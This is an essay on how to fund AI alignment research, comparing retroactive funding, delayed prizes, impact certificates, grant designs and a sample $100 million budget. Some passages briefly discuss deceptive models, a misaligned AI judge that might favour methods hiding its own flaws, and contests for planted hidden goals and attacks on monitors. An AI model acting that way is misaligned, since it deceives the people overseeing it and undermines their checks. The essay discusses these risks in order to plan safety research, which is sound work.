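The largest trial so far comes from Optimism, which runs a network for cheaper transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Its retroactive funding pays for software, research and teaching that have already helped the network. Vitalik Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) reports that 22 voters divided $1 million among 58 projects. In the third round, according to Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, 146 voters gave 501 of 644 projects a total of 30 million OP. OP is Optimism's own token, and the awards were worth about $90 million at the time.

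The theory was that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. OSO, which has evaluated the programme since its second round, found this only partly true in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*. Voters in the third round felt overwhelmed and struggled to tell weak projects from good ones that few people had heard of. A project needed 17 votes to receive any funding, so borderline projects campaigned for votes. OSO concluded that very large rounds turn into popularity contests.

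Smaller rounds worked better but still had problems. In the fifth round, each voter judged only 20 to 30 projects in one category, and experts and non-experts voted separately. The two groups chose quite differently. After seeing both sets of results, about 80% of the voters who answered a survey preferred the experts' choices. But the awards were too even, because many voters wanted to give every useful project something and disliked giving any project more than a tenth of the money. A large project could therefore have earned more by entering as five small ones. An alignment prize could similarly pay researchers more for dividing one result among five papers.

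OSO had no data showing that retroactive funding produced better outcomes than other funding. Optimism later published more favourable figures, which showed funded projects gaining deposits in the first half of 2025 while unfunded ones lost them. But the programme rewarded growth, so the funded projects would have looked better even if the money had no effect. Optimism also spent less than half as much on these awards as in a comparable earlier period, while its revenue hardly fell. Optimism counted this as a better return on its spending, but the figures could equally mean that the awards had never done much for revenue.

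Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding*, describes the model's spread to the blockchain projects Filecoin, Celo and Pocket Network and calls it the most widely adopted new way to fund public goods. Its adoption shows that funders like the idea, but is much weaker evidence that it works than a comparison of results would be.

### What a delayed dollar is worth

Delaney argues that paying later could easily be worth more than twice as much as paying now to a donor whose investments are growing quickly. Whether this is true depends on the researchers as well as the donor.

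If a funder sets aside $1 and earns a return of r a year, it has (1 + r)^T dollars after T years. Researchers would rather have money now, so they value that later sum at less than its face value. If their discount rate is d, each dollar set aside for a delayed prize is worth

((1 + r) / (1 + d))^T

times as much to them as a dollar paid immediately.

| Funder's return (r) | Researchers' discount rate (d) | Value after 3 years | Value after 10 years |
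|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 1.44 | 3.41 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 15% | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Delaying payment only helps if the funder's return is higher than the researchers' discount rate. Another commenter made this point to Delaney with the extreme case where everyone can double their money in a year, so a prize of £1 million today is worth as much as £2 million next year. Even with an annual return of 30% and a discount rate of 15%, it would take almost six years to reach Delaney's factor of two.

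Philanthropists can probably find better investments and take more risk than researchers can, but a researcher with poor investments may still have a high discount rate. Someone who has to borrow at 25% to pay the rent, or cannot borrow at all, values early money very highly. Clancy and colleagues cite research showing that grants are highly effective for start-ups that are short of money, because a grant certifies their quality and so attracts private investors. This suggests that good start-ups often can't raise money cheaply on their own. Alignment researchers may find it even harder, since most of their work will never earn revenue.

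A 30% return is also far from certain. A funder that wants to guarantee a fixed prize has to hold safe assets, which earn closer to 5%. If it keeps the money in AI company shares instead, the prize could shrink, so researchers will discount it more heavily.

Better judging could still make the wait worthwhile. The earlier example of a $200,000 project needed a prize of at least $1.85 million when a panel paid for 77% of successes and 23% of failures. If judges three years later would pay for 80% of successes and only 10% of failures, the prize would have to rise to about $2.2 million at a discount rate of 15%. But with two real successes among 100 entries, the total payout would fall from $44.6 million to about $25 million, because far fewer failures would win. Delay therefore seems most useful where today's judges often pay for failures, even if the funder's investments earn no more than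 usual.

### Letting investors do the waiting

Impact certificates let researchers get paid sooner. A researcher sells investors shares in any later award and uses the money to do the work. If a funder eventually decides the work was valuable, it buys the certificate and the shareholders split the payment.

Having investors fund the research in return for the prize could save the funder a lot of money. If judging is perfect but researchers have a discount rate of 50%, a prize paid after three years would have to be about $3.4 million to make the $200,000 project worthwhile. Investors who spread their money over many projects might accept a rate of 15%, which would reduce the prize to $1.5 million. They would also have a reason to look for promising researchers, which is part of a grantmaker's work.

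Trials have been much less impressive than the theory. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* describes one from 2023, in which investors spent $33,220 on 18 small forecasting projects. About six months later, five judges assessed the projects. Their median valuations totalled $21,125, and at those valuations only one project made its investors a profit. The organisers then chose to pay more for two projects they especially liked, which raised the total to $31,125. The most successful investor paid $300 for all the shares in a series of university workshops and received $7,500. That left the man who ran the workshops with none of the $7,500 and no financial reason to make them succeed.

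The judges also disagreed widely. One valued a project in India at $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined, but the median valuation was $1,000. The project wasn't finished, so the judges had to predict its value, which certificates were supposed to avoid. The organisers let its owners choose between $1,000 immediately and a later judgement that could pay anything from nothing to $10,000.

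In 2024, Manifund offered certificates to projects that had been turned down for Astral Codex Ten grants. Five funds agreed to consider buying the results a year later. Investors put only about $50,000 into 12 projects, while 33 others received $1.35 million in ordinary grants. The comparison is unfair to certificates, because the best projects had already received grants. But in a separate programme for the forecasting site Manifold, the best projects had attracted no investors, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. It had not yet found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. Nobody signed up when Manifund's founder later offered a session on the subject, according to Manifund's *What happened to impact markets*.

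These trials were too small to attract professional investors, so they don't rule out certificates for a $100 million prize. The strongest case for trying again is Timaeus, the alignment research group whose team helped found Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus got started with $143,000 from Manifund's grantmakers in August 2023. The group probably couldn't have waited three years for a prize. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant, and calculates that in a market for certificates, the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million.

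The calculation also shows how hard it is to assign credit afterwards. The 20% is a guess, and the $160 million is a payment for future research. That payment shows that a large funder now trusts the team, but it doesn't measure what the team's earlier results were worth. If certificates paid out on that basis, investors would back people who were likely to raise money, whether or not their research was right.

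### What remains hidden after ten years

Some of the most valuable alignment work would prevent problems, and that leaves little evidence of its value. Suppose a researcher persuades a company to abandon a training method that would have produced a deceptive model. Five years later, nobody can be sure the method would have done so. A rival who let the problem develop and then fixed it publicly would have a much stronger claim to the prize. A funder could reduce this bias by asking researchers to record their warnings at the time and by paying someone to test the abandoned method on a small model.

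Juries also tend to reward people they have heard of, and delay may make this worse. After ten years, a jury may remember the group that turned an idea into a popular tool but not the student who had the idea, who may have left the field. Juries can also under-reward large teams. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* reports that the top project in its third round received about 6,000 OP for each of its more than 100 contributors, while people who applied alone received about 15,000 OP each. The voters compared projects without adjusting for how many people had worked on them.

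In reply to Delaney, Austin Chen suggested an annual "Nobel prize for AI safety", in which a trusted panel would choose each year's best work and most of the reward would be prestige. The prize could be cheap and might make the field easier for outsiders to understand. But it would do little for unknown researchers unless the panel looked for them, and a year may be too short for the value of theoretical work to become clear.

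### Will the funder still pay?

The hold-up problem is severe with a hindsight prize because, once the award is due, the funder gains little by paying except a reputation for keeping promises. Manifund found that funders willing to pay for past work were the hardest participants to recruit, because most donors think about what their money will make happen next.

Optimism's programme shows how quickly priorities can change. In November 2024, Cervone's *Optimism Retro Funding* (2024) said that another 800 million OP was planned for future rounds. In July 2025, an Optimism board recommended spending 87 million OP over the following year. Six months later, Optimism announced that it would stop the programme for at least 12 months while it concentrated on business customers, and that it might use the reserved tokens for something else (*Season 9*, 2026). By August, it had committed only 9.5% of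 the tokens it had set aside for retroactive funding (*Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook*, 2026).

The remaining 778 million OP had also lost most of its value. A Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *Optimism擬以ETH退還定序器手續費拉攚夥伴 OP單日大漲約20%* (2026), put the price at about $0.12 on 31 October, compared with a peak of $4.84 in March 2024. At those prices, the reserve's value fell from nearly $3.8 billion to about $94 million. Someone who had started a long project hoping for a later award would have suffered from both the pause and the fall in price. A prize promised in AI company shares would carry a similar risk.

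Funders can also go bankrupt. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a contest for arguments about AI risk. FTX collapsed less than two months later. Nick Beckstead wrote in an update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid, and advised entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest the next year.

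Even a small risk of default matters over several years. If there is a 10% chance each year that the funder will fail or change its mind, the factor of 1.44 for a three-year delay falls to 1.05. The best protection is to put the money, in dollars, in an independent trust at the start, with trustees who can't return it to the donor. But this gives up much of the high return that made delay attractive.

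The most important period for alignment research may end before judges evaluate the work. A prize due in 2032 can still motivate someone in 2027, but the judges' conclusions will come too late to guide research on systems that companies build in 2029. Researchers who expect AI to transform the economy before the prize is paid may doubt that the money will be worth much to them, and if AI goes badly enough, nobody will be able to collect it.

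### Leaving the judging to future AI systems

Delaney's other argument for delay is that advanced AI could later do work that now takes experts' time. Current models barely beat chance at choosing between research plans, but an AI judging in hindsight would have an easier task because it could see what happened next. It could read every paper that used a technique, including obscure ones that a human jury would never read. It could also repeat the original experiments and train small models without a safeguard to estimate what the safeguard had prevented.

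A more ambitious version would wait for superintelligent juries and let them reward whoever had contributed most. This would give researchers almost no guidance on what to work on. They would have to predict what juries that don't exist yet would value, and whether those juries would honour a promise that people made years earlier.

The judge would also have to be a trustworthy AI, which is what the research is meant to produce. If alignment research had failed, a misaligned judge might favour methods that left its own flaws undetected, and people might not notice. The judge's developer could also have a conflict of interest, since some of its employees would probably be candidates for the prize. A funder could use models from several companies and let people overrule them, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

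Testing an AI judge on old research would be of limited value, because its training data probably shows which papers became famous. A better test would use invented histories of a research field, in which an obscure group made the crucial discovery and a famous one got the credit. A funder could run such tests for years before the first award was due, and keep a human jury if the models still gave the award to the famous group.

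## Grants for work that cannot be checked, and how to divide a budget

For some alignment research, such as theory about why models deceive, there may never be a judge good enough to tell whether it succeeded. A funder can still pay for the work with a grant, but it needs some other reason to expect the money to do good. Grantmakers mostly rely on the five reasons in this table.

| What the funder relies on | How it can fail | What failure looks like |
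|---|---|---|
| Choosing good people and letting them set the questions | Newcomers have no record, and success in one field may mean little in another | The same few institutions win every round |
| Peer review of proposals | Reviewers favour their own subfield and distrust unusual ideas | Grants go to work that is already nearly finished |
| A programme manager who moves money between projects | One person's mistake spreads to every project | All the projects rest on the same assumption, and none stops early |
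| Milestone payments | A team keeps to a plan that no longer makes sense | Every report arrives on time and the plan never changes |
| The prospect of another grant | Recipients hide bad news | Hardly anyone reports a failed project |

The best evidence on these methods comes from medicine, energy and defence, where economists could at least count citations, patents and later investment.

### Long grants to proven researchers

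In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third. It worked, and when the NIH renewed his grant in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

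In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether more scientists would take such risks if their funding allowed it. They compared the NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that funds people rather than projects. HHMI typically funds a scientist for five years, lets her change direction, and gives her two more years of funding if it decides not to renew. A standard NIH grant funds a specified project for three to five years, and the NIH is much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

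The comparison covered 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended on other funders such as the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimate that an HHMI appointment increased scientists' publications by 39% and the number of their papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This increase would be hard to explain if HHMI had only been good at spotting rising stars.

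The comparison is imperfect because HHMI did not choose people at random and its scientists had generous budgets. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists did. But the results support the theory that researchers explore more when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards later success. HHMI's reviews worked roughly this way. HHMI dropped about 16% of its scientists at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, and recent achievements clearly improved a scientist's chances of renewal only at the second.

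An alignment funder could copy HHMI's lenient first review, stricter second review and two years of exit funding. The exit funding would help because a theorist who would lose her salary immediately has a strong reason not to admit that an idea has failed. The delay before results appear is a bigger problem. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only four or five years after their appointment, so similar grants made in 2027 might not show their value until 2032. Selection would also be harder, because HHMI could look for people who had already published a major paper independently of their mentors, and few alignment theorists have a comparable record.

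### Reviewers who know the work, and favour it

Peer reviewers who work on the same subject as an applicant know the most about that subject, but they may also want it to get more money. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, measured both effects using almost 100,000 NIH applications.

NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had equal numbers of related reviewers but different numbers of related permanent members. Each additional related permanent member raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a substantial improvement in the application would have.

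Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were, and could measure this because NIH applicants often propose work they have nearly finished and publish it even if they don't get the grant. By that measure, related reviewers were biased but also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. Removing their influence would have lowered the quality of the funded research, measured by later publications and citations, by 2% to 3%.

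Strictly barring reviewers who know an applicant's work might do more harm than good, particularly in a field as small as alignment. But in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warns that a clubby field can put off newcomers, and a measure based on citations leaves out people who never joined. Citations may also favour fashionable work. If most alignment researchers share a mistaken assumption, their reviews and citations will probably both favour work based on it.

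Even good reviewers can make only rough distinctions. A study described in Lab Manager's *Researchers Peer Review System for Awarding NIH Grants Is Flawed* found that reviewers could separate the top fifth of proposals from the bottom half, but their rankings within the top fifth barely predicted which projects would be cited most. A funder probably gains little from long arguments about which proposals get the last few grants.

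Reviewers are also more likely to lower a score after seeing a colleague's criticism than to raise it after seeing praise, according to experiments reported in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, in which 369 evaluators assessed 97 projects. A committee that discusses every proposal until it agrees will therefore tend to reject the unusual ones. A funder could let each reviewer approve one proposal a year over the others' objections.

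### Small first grants and rigid second ones

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small firms. The department ranks the applicants in each competition, so Howell could compare firms just above the cutoff with very similar firms just below it. A grant of about $150,000 in the first of the programme's two phases raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, according to an earlier draft, Howell (2014). The first-phase grant also increased patenting and revenue.

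The second grant, of $1 million, had almost no measurable effect. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell attributes this partly to the eligibility rules. A firm could not apply if it had changed its business strategy or if investors owned more than half of it. Nearly 40% of first-phase winners didn't apply, and a disproportionate number of those had already attracted venture capital, so the larger grants went to a weaker group.

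Howell thinks the grants work because they pay for a prototype, whereas Clancy and colleagues think the grants work by sending a signal to investors. Like Howell, Santoleri and colleagues find in *The effects of R&D grants* that the money matters more than the signal. This is encouraging for alignment research, where a first grant can pay for an experiment even if no investor cares who won it.

A US Air Force programme provides further evidence against specifying too much. In its conventional competitions, firms had to propose something narrowly specified, such as a replacement for a particular silver paint. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force needed. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology and increased the firm's patenting and venture capital funding, while winning a conventional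 one had no measurable effect on any of these. Part of the difference came from the kinds of firms that entered, but open awards also had larger effects among firms that applied to both types of competition.

Milestones suit rocket development because anyone can see whether an engine fired. NASA turned to them after withdrawing a contract under which Kistler Aerospace was to resupply the International Space Station. But a theorist who has to prove a certain lemma by June may prove a trivial one instead, or keep working on the original after discovering that it doesn't matter. For her, a better milestone is a report on which approaches failed and what she now wants to try. The funder can then decide whether to keep supporting her, without holding her to the original plan.

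### The Alignment Project

The UK's Alignment Project combines several of these methods. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 using five criteria, none of which required a test of success: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. The shortlisted teams worked with its staff on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, or about one in 13 applicants, and the average grant was roughly £450,000.

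Recipients can also get computing credits and regular advice from one of the institute's alignment researchers. Advising is a light form of active management, and it gives the institute a chance to notice a failing project before the final report.

The project's funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. AI companies could have an interest in steering money away from research that makes their products look unsafe. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence which proposals are selected and only lets the project fund more proposals that have already passed review. This is a sensible arrangement for any donor with a conflict of interest.

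Even grants can have strict payment terms. The AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund awards £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits. According to the institute's *Grants*, it pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient submits a milestone-based report, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A new nonprofit might struggle to wait a month for its money, though a university easily can.

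Recipients have a weaker prospect of another grant than it first seemed. When UK AISI announced the awards, it said the next round would open in summer 2026, but it did not. UK AISI does expect to run other academic grants, and recipients still want to impress other funders.

It is too early to know how much the 60 projects will achieve, but in three years the institute could help to answer that by comparing the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out with the winners that had similar scores. In a future round, it could fund the clearly best proposals and choose among the borderline ones by lottery, which would make the comparison fairer and save the reviewers some work. With so few projects, only a large difference would show up.

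### Whether a few dozen people can place a billion dollars

Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, or perhaps 70 to 90 counting managers and advisers. The lower estimate has circulated widely, but Hazell spent only 20 minutes on it and had little confidence in it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 109 full-time staff at 11 funders, including 70 at Coefficient Giving and only two at the OpenAI Foundation, which may give $250 million this year.

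If 30 to 60 people have to place this year's expected $1.75 billion, each is responsible for $29 million to $58 million. Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to examine them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expects each new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time finding founders for projects that didn't exist yet, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

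Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund entrusts millions to temporary evaluators. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other donors, some could use more money but not as well as the alternatives, and others are waiting for a review. Both seem right, because giving away another $50 million would be easy but finding the best use for it takes time.

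A funder can also increase how much it spends per staff member. Coefficient Giving has increased its commitments roughly sixfold in two years, partly by making larger grants and requiring fewer approvals. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. The organisation approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. But large, quick grants favour people the funder already trusts, and a bad decision wastes more money.

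Dividing the work differently can also save labour. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that an application asks one person to diagnose what the field needs, design a project and show that they can carry it out. If specialists designed the projects beforehand, grantmakers would only have to judge whether an applicant could run one.

Whether prizes avoid the shortage, as their advocates argue, depends on how much labour judging takes. A grantmaker who awards $30 million in 2,000 working hours awards $15,000 an hour. If ARC spent five hours on each of the 197 proposals in its ELK contest, it awarded about $280 an hour. Judging conceptual entries also takes experienced researchers, while Muehlhauser says that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. A contest like ELK therefore needs more labour per dollar than grants do, from people who are harder to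 find.

The advocates are right about results that software can check. A $1 million prize for a machine-checked proof might take months to design but almost no work to judge.

### Combining push and pull

Grants and prizes work well together when they pay for different stages. A grant could pay a researcher to find out whether deceptive models share some internal trace. Nobody would attempt that for a prize if the answer is probably no. If she finds a trace in small models, a funder could offer a prize for a tool that uses it to pick out deceptive models in a hidden set. A prize adds much less when grants already cover the work. Resolution has $160 million for alignment research, so a $1 million prize for solving a problem its staff are already working on might only give them a bonus.

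Entrants without savings need some support before they can win anything. In the earlier example of a $200,000 project judged by a single panel, the smallest workable prize was $1.85 million. Giving every entrant a cash stipend doesn't reduce that amount, because people who submit worthless entries keep the stipend too.

A funder can reduce the prize payout by providing computing power, which lowers the cost of honest work and is of little use to anyone else if the funder limits what people can run. Suppose computing makes up $120,000 of an honest team's $200,000 cost and the funder provides it. The team then has to recover only $80,000, so the smallest prize that would attract it falls to about $740,000. With ten honest teams and 90 worthless entries, the funder spends $1.2 million on computing, and the total payout falls from $44.6 million to about $17.8 million. Cash is still useful for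 people who couldn't otherwise pay their rent, but the funder should first check that they intend to do the work.

Shared data can limit duplicated effort. If 30 teams each spend $50,000 building the same set of test models, together they waste nearly $1.5 million. A funder could instead pay one team to build the set and publish it before the contest starts. The final tests should still use different models, made by other people.

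### An illustrative $100 million

The amounts below are illustrative. They exclude the cost of the funder's own staff and are meant for a funder that cares about all six kinds of work and has no special access to AI companies.

| Work | Amount | Mechanism | Success test | Judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of why models deceive | $30 million | Five-year grants of $1.5 million to 20 researchers | None, but a lenient review after two years and a strict one after five | Outside researchers, including some sceptics | Nobody can yet recognise a correct theory reliably |
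| Exploratory experiments | $20 million | 100 first grants of $150,000, then $500,000 each for the ten most promising | None for the first grant, then what the team learned | A programme manager and two reviewers | Newcomers need money to start, and repeating every experiment would cost too much |
| Training methods for known failures | $10 million | $8 million in contracts for tests, $2 million in prizes | Beating the best score from AI agents on a held-out test | Software | Agents search for methods cheaply, so good tests are scarcer |
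| Tools for finding hidden goals | $20 million | $12 million in milestone payments for planting flaws, $8 million in prizes | Finding planted goals with few false alarms | Organisers who have published a commitment to the answers | The contest can be only as good as its planted flaws |
| Monitors and other safeguards | $15 million | $9 million in grants to build and repair them, $6 million in bounties | An attack that works again when somebody else tries it | An independent laboratory | Demonstrated attacks are easy to confirm, but bounties don't pay for repairs |
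| Mathematical guarantees | $5 million | $3 million in grants to find useful conjectures, $2 million in prizes for proofs | A complete formal proof | Proof-checking software | AI is good at proofs, so choosing what to prove is now the harder part |

Grants and contracts take $70 million, prizes and bounties $18 million, and milestone payments $12 million. There is no AMC, because none of the six has a finished product with willing buyers.

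Now suppose AI agents can repeat a typical exploratory experiment for $5,000 instead of the $150,000 it originally cost. Checking 100 finished experiments would then cost $500,000 rather than $15 million, so the funder could offer prizes for newly discovered failures that the agents can reproduce.

If an experiment has a one in five chance of finding such a failure and the check is nearly perfect, the smallest workable prize is $750,000. Moving $10 million out of the exploratory grants would pay for the checks and 12 prizes. The same money would pay for 66 grants, which would produce about 13 successes if every recipient were capable and did the work. The prizes are better only if at least one grant in ten would go to somebody who couldn't or wouldn't do the work. That seems likely with newcomers, and the prizes would also spare the grantmakers 66 investigations. But it makes sense to keep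 the other $10 million in grants, because many newcomers couldn't afford to spend $150,000 on a one in five chance of winning a prize.

Grants and contracts would then take $60 million, and prizes and bounties $28 million, including the cost of the checks. The other five lines would barely change, because software already scores the training methods and checks the proofs, and most of the cost of a contest for auditing tools is for planting the flaws.

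The $30 million for theory would stay in grants even if reviews were free, because only more accurate judging would be a reason to move it. Cheap reviews do not stop a panel from paying for failures, and asking the same AI model for a hundred more opinions would mostly repeat its mistakes.
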